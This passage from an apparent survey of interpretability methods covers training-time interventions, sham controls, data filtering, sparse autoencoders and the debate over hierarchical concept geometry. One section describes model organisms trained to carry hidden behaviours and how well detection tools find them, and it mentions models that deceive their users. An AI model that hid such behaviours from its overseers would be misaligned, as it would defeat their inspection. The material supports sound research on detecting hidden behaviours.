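where A is a fixed matrix of zeros and ones. Each row of A picks out some of the input bits, and the output bit is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The researchers added a multiple of A to each head's attention scores, which biased the heads towards the right bits. When each output depended on eight bits, the unmodified model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the model with the bias converged in under 1,000.

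In that task, A is arguably most of the answer, since only the odd-or-even calculation is left to learn. The other task, which avoids this objection, uses cellular automata, rows of cells in which a lookup table sets each cell's colour from three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The model has to infer from the earlier rows which of 256 tables applies, and the bias supplies only the positions of the relevant cells. With rows of 512 cells, the unmodified model again made no progress in 10,000 steps, while the biased model began to learn almost immediately. The biased model's initial delay was about 100 steps for every row length tested, whereas the unmodified model's delay grew with row length.

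The bottleneck in these tasks was therefore finding the relevant cells. This is less certain for language, because both tasks use patterns fixed by position. Baherwani and colleagues note that content-dependent patterns, such as looking for an earlier occurrence of the same word, may behave differently.

### Controlling what the model reads

A researcher can also keep the training objective fixed and change the data. For most language models, nobody can say with confidence what the training text did not contain. This is much clearer for the model in *LittleLearner* (2026). Li, Zeller and colleagues filtered a large collection of educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens of material suitable for American elementary schools, up to grade 5, and trained a 5-billion-parameter model on it. As a control, they trained a model of the same size with the same recipe on unfiltered pages.

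The filter removed texts with too many words that children learn late, texts that a classifier judged too advanced, and texts with algebraic notation or specialised terms. It was deliberately strict, rejecting all the advanced texts and about 65 per cent of the elementary ones in a test collection with known grade levels. It let through about 2.5 per cent of a separate collection of 6,000 advanced passages, but Li and colleagues found concepts above grade 5 in only three of these.

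A search of the final corpus for 126 advanced terms found matches in 0.09 per cent of passages. That share is small, but the corpus is very large and models can learn facts from a few mentions. The filter therefore makes exposure to an advanced concept rare but does not rule it out.

The restriction had a clear effect: LittleLearner did far worse on science questions above grade 5 than on elementary ones, while the control did about equally well on both. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, LittleLearner described it as a cat with two faces. On grade 8 mathematics, it scored near the bottom of the scale at all three sizes tested, from 0.6 to 5 billion parameters. Further training on unfiltered mathematics questions helped no more than further training on elementary ones.

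These results are about behaviour, but the same pair of models could also be used to study features. For example, a researcher could look for a latent for algebraic equations in both. If LittleLearner had one, it would have needed no more than a trace of algebra in training to form it. Li and colleagues also propose tracking how LittleLearner's representations change as it moves from whole numbers to fractions, but they have not yet run such an experiment.

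A missing latent would be harder to interpret, because the filter changed more than the topics. Even among elementary texts, the ones it removed were longer and used more difficult words. LittleLearner also had more capacity for simple material, which may be why its smallest version beat the control of the same size on elementary mathematics. The latent might be missing because the corpus had no algebra, because its sentences were simpler, or because the SAE used its dictionary for other features.

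Researchers can also add training data instead of removing it. Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial sequences before training them on ordinary text. The models then tended to develop the ability to repeat words from earlier in a text sooner, but they did not consistently develop the ability to complete numbered lists sooner. Baherwani and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they used only four random seeds and the timing varied widely between them.

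The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out a further problem for experiments on narrower features. Researchers must know which texts contribute to a capability before they can filter it out. School grades offer a ready-made way to separate out the texts for algebra, but nothing similar exists for sarcasm.

### Sham interventions

An intervention on one structure also changes how the rest of the network learns. Chen and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, the slopes that guide training. A penalty that makes these gradients larger therefore leads to smaller steps on the original task, so it could slow the learning of grammar even if it had nothing to do with syntax.

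Penalizing attention between grammatically linked words also discourages attention to nearby words, because linked words are often close together. Chen and colleagues did find that the suppressed model paid less attention to nearby words. They acknowledge that a pattern closely associated with syntactic attention, rather than syntactic attention itself, could explain their results.

Surgeons face a similar problem when they test an operation, because anaesthesia and an incision have effects of their own. In some trials, the control group therefore receives a sham operation, with the incision but not the procedure. For syntactic attention, a sham could penalise attention between words that have no direct grammatical link:

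L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ′ Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ R(i)} γ(i, j)

R(i) contains as many words as D(i), at similar distances from word i. In "the bird builds ugly nests", the sham might penalise attention between "builds" and "ugly", which are adjacent but not directly linked. The researcher would choose λ′ so that both penalties have gradients of the same average size. Using the same coefficient for both would not ensure this, because a model may attend much less to unlinked words to begin with.

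The effect of syntactic attention is therefore the difference between the suppressed model and the sham model, rather than the unmodified one. Chen and colleagues don't report a sham model. If one had scored 0.71 for grammar, 0.03 of the observed drop from 0.74 to 0.67 would have come from having a penalty at all, and only 0.04 from losing syntactic attention.

The sham penalty should follow the same schedule as the real one. Chen and colleagues suggest that changing the regulariser does the most harm during a rapid transition in learning. If lifting the sham penalty at step 6,000 did as much harm as lifting the real one, the cause would be the sudden change in the objective. If it did little harm, the explanation would have to involve syntax.

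Other interventions need other shams:

| Intervention | Sham of equal size | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biasing attention towards the known pattern A | A bias of the same strength towards a shuffled A, with as many ones in each row | Any sharp attention pattern speeds up learning |
| Transplanting a head's final weights | Transplanting another head that changed about as much during training | Any final weights improve an early model |
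| Removing texts about a topic | Removing as much text on an unrelated topic, matched for length and difficulty | Any reduction in variety has this effect |

Of these experiments, Dahiya and Blondin's transplant of eight other heads comes closest to a sham transplant. It is a demanding comparison in one respect, because it changed eight heads where the real transplant changed one, and still achieved much less.

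One sham may happen to disturb something relevant, so it is better to use several, each with several seeds. This takes a lot of computing time. Li and colleagues needed 100 hours on eight GPUs for one 5-billion-parameter model, so five seeds each of an unmodified model, a real intervention and a single sham would take 12,000 GPU-hours. Researchers can reduce this by starting all three conditions from a checkpoint saved shortly before the feature forms. The conditions then also share everything the model learned up to that point, but the experiment can no longer test whether earlier training mattered.

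## Holding the training recipe fixed when comparing explanations

Researchers can also test an explanation method by changing a model's training. Suppose a tool reveals a hidden preference in one model but misses it in another that behaves the same way and differs only in its training. The first model's training probably made the preference easier to detect. A team that tried the tool only on that model would have attributed the result entirely to the tool.

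### One behaviour, seven recipes

Developers of such tools often test them on model organisms, language models that researchers have deliberately trained to show some unusual behaviour, so that they know what a tool should find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the results depend on how the behaviour got into the model. They chose three harmless behaviours: giving false advice about baking cakes (such as using butter straight from the freezer), favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in answers about military subjects. They trained each one into two open models with about a billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, in four basic ways:

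- Transcripts: the finished model trains on conversations that show the behaviour.
- Documents: it trains on articles, advertisements and other texts that imply the behaviour.
- Preference pairs: it trains on pairs of answers and learns to prefer the one that shows the behaviour.
- Integrated preference pairs: the researchers rerun a stage of OLMo's original training, which uses about 378,000 such pairs, with less than 2.5 per cent of them carrying the behaviour. For Gemma, they added this stage.

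They ran each of the first three with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, for a total of seven recipes and 42 models. Reruns and variants brought the total to 61 models. They also trained 96 "students" by distillation, meaning that each student learned a behaviour only from the answers of a model that already showed it.

One of the tools was the activation oracle, a language model that describes activations in words. It received the differences between an organism's activations and those of the model it came from, on prompts unrelated to the behaviour. Another language model then tried to name the behaviour from these descriptions alone.

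| Models | Average accuracy of the guesses (%) |
|---|---|
| All directly trained organisms | 41.1 |
| Integrated preference pairs only | 10.8 |
| Students of organisms trained on transcripts | 28.9 |
| Students of organisms trained on documents | 21.7 |
| Students of organisms trained on ordinary preference pairs | 6.0 |
| Students of organisms trained on integrated preference pairs | 4.8 |

The researchers measured how often a judge would accept a wrong guess by applying the judge for one behaviour to models trained on another. The upper bound on this error rate was between 2.7 and 6.4 per cent at one layer and zero at the other, so the lowest averages in the table may be little more than noise.

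The integrated recipe is the closest of the seven to how a behaviour might arise by accident in ordinary training. Its scores were about the lowest or second-lowest for every behaviour on both base models, whether the method was the oracle or steering, which adds the activation difference to the model while it generates text. SAEs revealed almost nothing, and in the main SAE test, on Gemma, the share of relevant latents exceeded the noise threshold for only one of twelve organisms (0.062 against a threshold of 0.057).

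In eight comparisons on OLMo, adding unrelated data substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times, whereas earlier work had found that it reliably makes a behaviour harder to find. When Szablewski and colleagues trained the submarine behaviour on newly generated conversations instead of adapted existing ones, it was also generally harder to find with steering and with a tool that reads tokens from activations.

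### Matching models before comparing them

A model that mentions submarines in every answer is easier to diagnose than one that does so occasionally, regardless of how each was trained. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the organisms showed each behaviour about equally often. They tuned on one set of prompts and checked the match on another set of 435. Nearly all the OLMo organisms showed the behaviour at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated one. The exceptions were the cake models trained on documents, which showed it about 24 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the integrated model.

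A tolerance of six points is close to the tightest that 435 prompts can support. At a rate of 30 per cent, each estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 3.1. But the same tolerance is much looser for a rare behaviour. OLMo recommended Italian food in 3 per cent of relevant answers before this training. Afterwards, the rates ranged from 9.2 to 14.5 per cent, so one recipe added 6.2 points and another 11.5, nearly twice as much. A better rule for rare behaviours would be to match recipes on their increase over the base model, within a proportional tolerance.

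The models should also match in other ways that could reveal the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues checked that the model organisms rarely showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts (0.14 per cent of the time on average) and that a language model could not guess it from their ordinary output. The OLMo submarine models trained on documents failed the second check, so the researchers left them out of the main results.

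Differences in general ability can also affect a comparison. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares two organisms that show the same behaviour at similar rates but differ greatly in their ability to hold a conversation. It warns that results from a damaged organism may not generalise. If training has disrupted much of a model, a tool may be detecting the disruption instead of the behaviour.

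To match models on behaviour, the experimenter has to change other parts of the training recipe. The OLMo submarine model needed 368 examples with undiluted preference pairs and 3,040 with diluted transcripts. The study therefore compares whole recipes and can't isolate the effect of the training objective. An experimenter who wants to measure that effect should also compare models after equal amounts of training and report both results.

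### Weight decay and sparse autoencoders

A recipe can affect interpretability even when nobody is trying to train in a particular behaviour. Weight decay is a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In its usual form, the update is

w ← (1 − ηd)w − ηg

where w is a weight, η the learning rate, d the weight decay and g the gradient-based update. With η = 0.001 and d = 0.01, a weight with no gradient would shrink by about 10 per cent over 10,000 steps. With d = 0.1 it would shrink by about 63 per cent.

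*Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* describes an experiment with 64 small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of square patches. The researchers trained the transformers on traffic signs with varied hyperparameters, then trained SAEs on their activations. Weight decay had the largest effect on how the SAEs behaved. In models whose SAEs had more selective latents and fewer dead ones (latents that never activate), the SAE reconstructions of deep layers also preserved more of the model's performance.

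When several hyperparameters vary together, the effect of one may be mistaken for the effect of another. The researchers therefore added a matched sweep of weight decay. They found a sharp threshold near 0.01, below which the SAEs kept reusing the same small set of latents and above which they used a diverse set. A team that tested a new type of SAE only on a model below the threshold might blame the SAE for a problem caused by the model's training.

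The threshold alone does not show that weight decay creates better features, because it could have another cause, such as a change in accuracy. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) found that a vision transformer's accuracy falls quickly when weight decay is too high, so researchers sweeping weight decay should report accuracy at every setting and compare SAEs only where accuracy is about equal.

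Another is a change in the size of the activations. If all activations double in size, an SAE's squared error for the same relative mistake is four times as large, while the penalty for an active latent stays the same. Training with the same settings then favours using more latents. To test whether scale caused the threshold, an experimenter can rescale the activations of every model to the same average length before training the SAEs and check whether the threshold disappears.

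Weight decay may also matter in language models, because Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that it makes representations easier to separate with a linear classifier. That could help linear probes directly, but it does not imply that SAEs would have a threshold at the same value, or any threshold.

### Equal accuracy and opposite maps

Models that perform equally well can still differ internally. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) showed this with patch decoding, a popular way of explaining vision transformers. These models usually have a class token in addition to the image patches, and they pass that token's final vector to the classifier. Patch decoding instead applies the classifier to each patch. In a photograph of an elephant, one would expect the patches showing the elephant to get the highest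 "elephant" scores.

For each image, the researchers compared the average score of the object's patches with that of the background. They called a model aligned if the object scored higher in at least two thirds of images, inverted if it did so in less than a third, and unexplainable in between. Here are four of the 25 public classifiers they tested:

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Images in which the object scores higher (%) |
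|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, standard training | 91.9 | 98.7 |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 92.4 | 6.4 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 90.6 | 1.4 |

The first two models have the same architecture and almost the same accuracy, but the one trained with sharpness-aware training has inverted maps. This method searches for weights that still work well after small changes. Public models usually differ in several parts of their recipes, so this pair does not prove that the optimiser was responsible.

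Schaffer and colleagues trained their own models on artificial images, each with a small random patch as the object and noise as the background. They varied the contrast between object and background, along with other settings, and trained each configuration with three seeds. Some models were classifiers, and others learned to match each image with a paired vector, much as CLIP matches images with text. The classifiers tended to produce aligned maps when the background varied more than the object, and inverted maps when it varied less. The matching models produced aligned maps mostly when object and background varied about equally.

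These were only tendencies. In one configuration of the matching models, the three seeds produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model. All three learned from the same data distribution and performed similarly on the task. The researchers excluded the 11 of 243 matching runs that failed to converge, so failed training does not explain the differences.

They also proved that a toy transformer can compute the best possible classification with any of the three kinds of map. A simplified version shows how. Let eₙ be the evidence for "elephant" in patch n. The model stores it as eₙ/α, and attention then multiplies by α and adds up all the patches. The class token receives

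α Σₙ (eₙ/α) = Σₙ eₙ

which is the same for every α. Each patch also receives this sum, but a skip connection adds the patch's own stored value:

score of patch n = eₙ/α + Σₘ eₘ

Suppose the object has evidence 6 and three background patches have 1 each, for a total of 9. With α = 1, the object scores 15 and each background patch scores 10. With α = −1, the object scores 3 and each background patch scores 8. With α = 100, the object and background scores are almost equal. The class token receives 9 in all three versions, so testing the model's answers could not distinguish them.

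An inverted map therefore doesn't indicate a faulty model. Patch decoding may also fail on the next model even if it produced an aligned map on this one. Researchers should check the map's direction on images with known object positions before using it on a new model. Checking the average direction may not be enough, because in one layer of the public model DINOv2-L/14, the maps were inverted for animals and unexplainable for everything else.

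### Crossing recipes with methods

Researchers can use a crossed design to test whether one explanation method is better than another or just better suited to one model. They train models with several recipes and several seeds per recipe, then apply every method to every model. Four recipes with five seeds each require 20 trained models. Adding another method requires no more training unless the method itself has to be trained.

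The score of method m on the model trained with recipe r and seed s can be written as

y = μ + Rᵣ + Mₘ + (RM)ᵣₘ + Sᵣₛ + ε

where μ is the overall average, R the effect of the recipe and M the effect of the method. S is the effect of the particular training run and ε the remaining noise. The term RM is the interaction, which measures how far a method does better or worse with one recipe than the separate effects of method and recipe would predict.

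Suppose that two tools try to identify a trained-in behaviour, with these average success rates over five seeds:

| | Transcripts | Integrated preference pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Tool B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| A minus B | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.025 |

The two tools' scores differ within each column, even though their averages are about the same. The interaction is 0.20 − (−0.15) = 0.35. Both tools read the same models, so the researchers should subtract B's score from A's within each seed. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.08, the 95 per cent interval for the interaction runs from about 0.23 to 0.47.

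An interaction does not always change the ranking, because A could be better with both recipes but by different amounts. Whether that counts as an interaction may depend on the scale. Scores of 0.80 and 0.40 have the same ratio as scores of 0.10 and 0.05, but a larger difference. To claim that the ranking reverses, the researchers need a separate interval for A's advantage with each recipe, one entirely above zero and the other entirely below. In this example the intervals are about 0.10 to 0.30 and −0.25 to −0.05, so the claim holds.

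In the model organisms, the ranking of two training recipes reverses between adjacent layers. Szablewski and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts activations into tokens by applying the model's final unembedding matrix, and measured how much probability fell on tokens related to submarines. At layer 14 of OLMo, the score was 0.101 for undiluted preference pairs and 0.003 for undiluted transcripts. At layer 15, the last, it was 0.208 for the preference pairs and 0.687 for the transcripts. A researcher who had chosen one layer in advance would have been confident in a ranking that depended on that choice.

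These scores can't be compared directly with the oracle's accuracy, because they are probabilities and the accuracy is a success rate, but researchers can still compare how each method ranks the recipes. Whether a recipe makes models more interpretable can also depend on the measure. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza changed the training objective of vision transformers and obtained more concentrated circuits, but no more selective neurons.

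*ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng) crossed SAE settings with five pretrained vision transformers, training 60 SAEs on the same images. The choice of transformer explained over 60 per cent of the variance on five of seven measures, and over 90 per cent on three. SAE settings mattered most only for reconstruction error. A comparison of SAEs on a single transformer would have missed the larger source of variation. But with only five pretrained models, we can't tell how much of the transformer's share comes from the training recipe and how much from the seed.

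The number of seeds an experiment needs depends on where training starts. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the OLMo cake models with two other data orders, the scores hardly changed. But every run of a given recipe started from the same finished or nearly finished model, whereas Schaffer and colleagues trained from scratch and got opposite results from different seeds. The cake result is also weak evidence of stability because the tools rarely found that behaviour, and scores near zero have little room to vary. The seed used for the explanation method also matters, as Chanin's comparison of SAE variants showed.

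### From purpose-built models to ordinary ones

The main argument for purpose-built models is that they can serve as positive controls. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* lists finding a model organism's hidden goal as an example of a proxy task.

Some findings also hold across quite different models. Students were harder to read than directly trained organisms for every behaviour and both base models. The opposite maps that Schaffer and colleagues found in the tiny vision transformers they trained on artificial images also appear in public models with high accuracy, though the conditions that produce them may differ.

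There is much less reason to expect the scores themselves to hold for other models. The organisms that most resembled ordinarily trained models were among the hardest to interpret, so a tool's success on the usual kind of organism probably overstates how well it works on other models. The tools also worked best with access to the model from before the behaviour was added, and many deployed models have no such reference. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from earlier stages of training to be even harder to find, but they changed only late stages. Their models were also small and the added behaviours harmless, so a larger model that deceives its users might be harder to interpret, or easier if the deception requires more elaborate computation.

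As with synthetic data, a tool's failure is somewhat more informative than its success, because a tool that misses a strong, narrowly trained behaviour is unlikely to find a subtler one. But a tool built to find structures that form over long training could fail on a quickly trained model organism and still work on an ordinary model.

Better test models need not take much compute. An integrated run took about four hours on four high-end GPUs, while ordinary fine-tuning took about half an hour on one. Student models of organisms trained on ordinary preference pairs were at least as hard to interpret as the integrated organisms, and making them did not require rerunning the full preference stage.

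A team with several training recipes can measure how well its choice of tool carries over to a new recipe. It leaves out one recipe, picks the tool that does best on the others, and checks whether that tool also does best on the one left out. It repeats this for each recipe. If the chosen tool often fails to do best on the left-out recipe, the team has no grounds for expecting it to do best on a deployed model, whose recipe was not in the test.

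## Testing geometric relationships between features

Many interpretability claims are about how features are arranged, for instance that related concepts lie close together or that general and specific concepts lie at right angles. Training can produce such a pattern, but so can the number of dimensions, a transformation the researcher applied beforehand, or the way the researcher compiled the word lists. One dispute about hierarchical concepts involves all of these, and both sides ran controls.

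### Concepts as vectors, hierarchies as right angles

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the last step of a language model, which gives the probability of each possible next token. The model turns a text into a final vector ℓ, and every token y in its vocabulary has an unembedding vector g(y). The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(ℓ · g(y)).

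Suppose a researcher adds αa to ℓ, where a is a vector for "animal". The odds of "dog" over "eagle" are then multiplied by

exp(α a · (g(dog) − g(eagle)))

A vector *a* that represents only the concept "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of mammals and birds, so it must have the same dot product with "dog" as with "eagle". In the ideal case, it has the same positive dot product with every animal word and a dot product of zero with every other word. Park and colleagues choose the length of *a* so that the positive value equals ‖*a*‖².

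They prove that if such vectors exist, hierarchies appear as right angles. With m for "mammal" and b for "bird",

a · (m − a) = 0 and a · (b − m) = 0

The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular vector that narrows "animal" to "mammal". A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, is represented by a polytope, the solid shape whose corners are the vectors for those values.

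To measure these angles, Park and colleagues first whiten the original unembedding vectors γ(y):

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Whitening centres the vocabulary and gives it the same spread in every direction. The model's output doesn't change if the researcher applies the matching inverse transformation to the final vector. The same is true of any other invertible transformation, so the model's behaviour alone can't show that whitened angles are the right ones to measure. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whether the directions that whitening picks out help to map representations from one language onto another, as they should if whitening reveals the natural geometry. Across 17 models and four language pairs, these directions gave no measurable gain in a comparison that matched how strongly each direction was stretched.

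### The WordNet tests

Park and colleagues took their concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They kept 593 noun and 364 verb concepts with at least 50 words each in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, and found largely similar results in LLaMA-3-8B. They estimated each concept's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which looks for a direction on which the concept's words score high and nearly alike:

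ℓ_w = (u · E[g_w]) u, where u is Cov(g_w)⁺ E[g_w] scaled to length one

Here g_w is the vector of a randomly chosen word from concept w, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse.

The theory predicts that g(y) · ℓ_w / ‖ℓ_w‖² is 1 for words in the concept and 0 for all others. The formula for ℓ_w guarantees that the average over the words used for fitting is exactly 1, even for a list of 50 unrelated words. Testing the prediction therefore requires words left out of the fitting. Park and colleagues fitted each vector to 80 per cent of a concept's words and scored the rest. For most noun concepts, the held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0.

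The paper's first version already included this comparison and heatmaps showing the predicted right angles, but it had no test of whether meaningless concepts would produce the same angles.

### What whitening does to any set of vectors

Golechha and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that they would, and that the orthogonality and polytope results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Part of their argument is a proof about whitening. Stack k token vectors with n dimensions as the rows of a matrix X, and leave out the centring for simplicity. Whitening gives

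Y = X (XᵀX/k)^(−1/2)

and the dot products between all the whitened vectors are the entries of

YYᵀ = k X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

If n = k and the vectors are linearly independent, the right-hand side is k times the identity matrix, so every pair of tokens is exactly orthogonal. A pseudo-inverse gives the same result when n is larger than k.

Whitening can remove the similarity between two tokens, as a two-dimensional example shows. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. Their average squared coordinates are 9 and 1, so whitening divides the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The resulting vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), have a cosine of 0.

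Made-up concepts then satisfy the theorem. Golechha and colleagues take six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions, and declare the first three to be "bleggs" and the last three "rubes". Token a is a kind of blegg called a "lant". If the whitened vectors have length one, the blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. Their dot product is 1/3, which is also the squared length of the blegg vector, so

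blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

(Their own write-up adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, which would give −2. The example works only with the lengths that Park and colleagues prescribe.)

Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make them all orthogonal. It comes as close as possible on average. If the whitened vectors all have the same length, the mean squared cosine between different tokens is

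(k − n) / (n(k − 1))

which no other arrangement of equally long vectors can beat. For Gemma-2B this gives a typical cosine of 0.022, the same as for random directions, and it does so regardless of what the model learned. However, it fixes only the average over some 33 billion pairs. "Dog" and "puppy" can remain close together after whitening, and so can all the names of animals. Whether they do is a question about the trained model, and the proof doesn't answer it.

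### Emotions, nonsense and random unembeddings

Golechha and colleagues also reran the original code on word lists that should not form hierarchies. An earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, used lists from ChatGPT. One set grouped emotions under joy, sadness, anger and so on. Words for joy scored close to zero on the sadness direction, although one might expect opposite emotions to point in opposite directions.

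Park replied that the plot didn't include a vector for joy. He estimated one from the same lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and the difference sadness − joy. The second cosine should be 0 for a parent and child, and would be 0.71 for two unrelated vectors of equal length. Sadness and joy therefore don't show the pattern predicted for hierarchies. The zero scores of joy words for sadness are also consistent with the theory, which predicts zero for every word that isn't about sadness. The critics' worry about steering still seems fair, because subtracting sadness won't produce joy if joy is not the opposite of sadness in this space.

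Park and colleagues answer that some contexts should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so the two need not be opposites under their inner product.

The other set was five "nonsense" lists of words such as toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. These also gave right angles and neat polytopes. A commenter, TomasD, pointed out that words ChatGPT supplies as random may not be random, and the post's author agreed that most of them named objects or living things. When TomasD drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary, polytopes still appeared, but their corners were nearer the centre than those for animals, and the right angles were less clear.

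In a third control, Golechha and colleagues kept the real animal lists but replaced the unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one. The right angles and polytopes appeared again, so the plots can't be evidence that training created the geometry.

### Polytopes in many dimensions

The polytope claim is the easier of the two to judge, because it was almost certain to hold. The triangle with corners at the concept vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) contains only points whose coordinates are non-negative and add up to 1. The coordinates of (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) add up to 0.9, so a fourth concept there would lie outside the triangle and form a new corner. A randomly placed fourth point lies outside with probability one, because a triangle has no volume.

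In 2,048 dimensions, the same holds for any shape with fewer than about 2,000 corners. Golechha and colleagues add that even with more corners than dimensions, a further random vector would be unlikely to fall inside the shape unless the number of categories were enormous.

Park replies that the polytope was defined, not discovered. The paper defines a category's representation as the polytope whose corners are its members' vectors, and the first version explicitly includes unnatural categories such as {dog, sandwich, running}. The testable claim is that the words belonging to each member should cluster at its corner, though Park acknowledges that they are slightly dispersed in practice. To show that this clustering is learned, a researcher would have to measure it on held-out words and compare the result with the same measurement for shuffled words.

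### Nested lists and shuffled vectors

In response to the criticism, Park and colleagues added baselines in a second version of their paper. One baseline replaced each concept's real parent with a random one. The cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was no longer near zero, so high dimension alone doesn't produce the predicted right angles.

In another experiment, they shuffled the unembeddings, giving each word the vector of some other word. The words on the list for "mammal" might then have the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and those on the list for "animal" might have the same three plus the vectors for "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The right angles were still there after shuffling. Shuffling preserves one property of the hierarchy, that every word on the child's list is also on the parent's.

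A simplified calculation shows why this is enough. Suppose all word vectors are orthogonal and have length one, and each concept vector is the average of its words' vectors. For a child list A and a parent list B, the dot product of the two averages is

|A ∩ B| / (|A| |B|)

If A lies inside B, this equals 1/|B|, which is also the parent's squared length, so the parent is exactly orthogonal to child minus parent. If the lists have no words in common, the dot product is zero and the cosine between the parent and child minus parent is

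−√(|A| / (|A| + |B|))

With 50 words for the child and 500 for the parent, the value is −0.30. LDA vectors are not simple averages, but the calculation accounts for both baselines.

Park and colleagues therefore estimated parent and child from separate words. The real vectors still gave right angles, but the shuffled ones no longer did. This is the most informative comparison in the dispute because shuffling removes only the connection between words and vectors. It keeps every vector, the whitening, the number of dimensions and the sizes of the lists. The shuffled vectors also failed the test on held-out words.

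| Control | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense lists | Right angles and polytopes | The plots don't need meaningful categories |
| Random unembeddings | Right angles and polytopes | The plots don't need training |
| Random parents | No right angles | High dimension alone is not enough |
| Shuffled vectors, nested lists | Right angles | Shared words are enough |
| Shuffled vectors, separate words | No right angles, unlike the real vectors | The real vectors carry information about categories |

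Golechha and colleagues were right about the original evidence, and the later comparison supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. If a "child" category is made of randomly chosen animals, such as penguin, tiger and goldfish, its vector will be roughly the animal vector plus noise, and the noise will be nearly orthogonal to the animal vector, even if parent and child share no words. Right angles therefore don't show that the model groups mammals together. Showing that requires held-out mammals to score higher than other animals along the direction m − a.

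The method is also limited to the final layer and, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes, to concepts whose members are single tokens. For example, "Babe Ruth" cannot be used as a member of "baseball player".

### The same hierarchy in word statistics

If the real vectors do carry the hierarchy, its origin still needs explaining. Park and colleagues derive it from what a concept vector should do to the model's output. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives a similar geometry from how often words appear near each other.

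They start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often, relative to their frequencies. The association falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps d between two words:

f(d) = α e^(−βd)

The embeddings of word2vec, a much simpler model from 2013, depend on the main eigenvectors of the matrix of these associations. Nava and Wyart prove that for a regular tree and any positive function f that decreases with distance, those eigenvectors split the tree from coarse to fine. The first is positive for every word, the next separates the two main branches, and later ones separate the smaller branches.

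The example is a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. With the fitted values α = 1.967 and β = 1.235, the split between plants and animals has an eigenvalue of about 2.7, while the splits between flower and tree and between bird and fish each have an eigenvalue of 1.8, so the broad distinction accounts for more of the variance. The predicted pattern appeared in word2vec embeddings for many trees sampled from WordNet, and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings.

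Word2vec is the control here because it learned from text but has no transformer layers. It shows the same pattern as Gemma, so the pattern is not evidence that Gemma has a mechanism specific to hierarchies. The pattern is still learned, because the associations come from the training text. The comparison also does not rule out that Gemma uses the geometry, and testing that would require an intervention.

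### Clusters of latents that are active together

SAE latents raise the same problems, with the added complication that the SAE is itself trained. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, asked whether latents that tend to be active in the same texts also have similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 latents at layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. Their best measure of association was the phi coefficient,

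φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁• m₀• m•₁ m•₀)

where m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both latents are active, m₀₀ the number in which neither is, m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one is, and the terms under the root are the totals for each latent. If two latents are active together in 40 of 1,000 blocks and each is active alone in another 10, φ is about 0.79. If they were independent, it would be about 0.

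Li and colleagues grouped the latents by this measure alone, without using their directions. With two groups, which they call lobes, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. They then tested whether the lobes also occupied different regions of space, in two ways:

- They grouped the latents a second time, by the cosines between their decoder directions, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above that for randomly permuted group labels.
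- They trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction, and tested it on a fifth of the latents. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that for random directions of length one.

Permuting the labels preserves the lobes, the group sizes and the directions, and breaks only the link between the two groupings. Using random directions preserves the lobes, the number of dimensions and the length of each vector, but removes all other structure, including any tendency to spread more in some directions than in others. Under both nulls, a latent's position is unrelated to when it is active. The results decisively rule this out, though a result many standard deviations from the null can still reflect a weak link.

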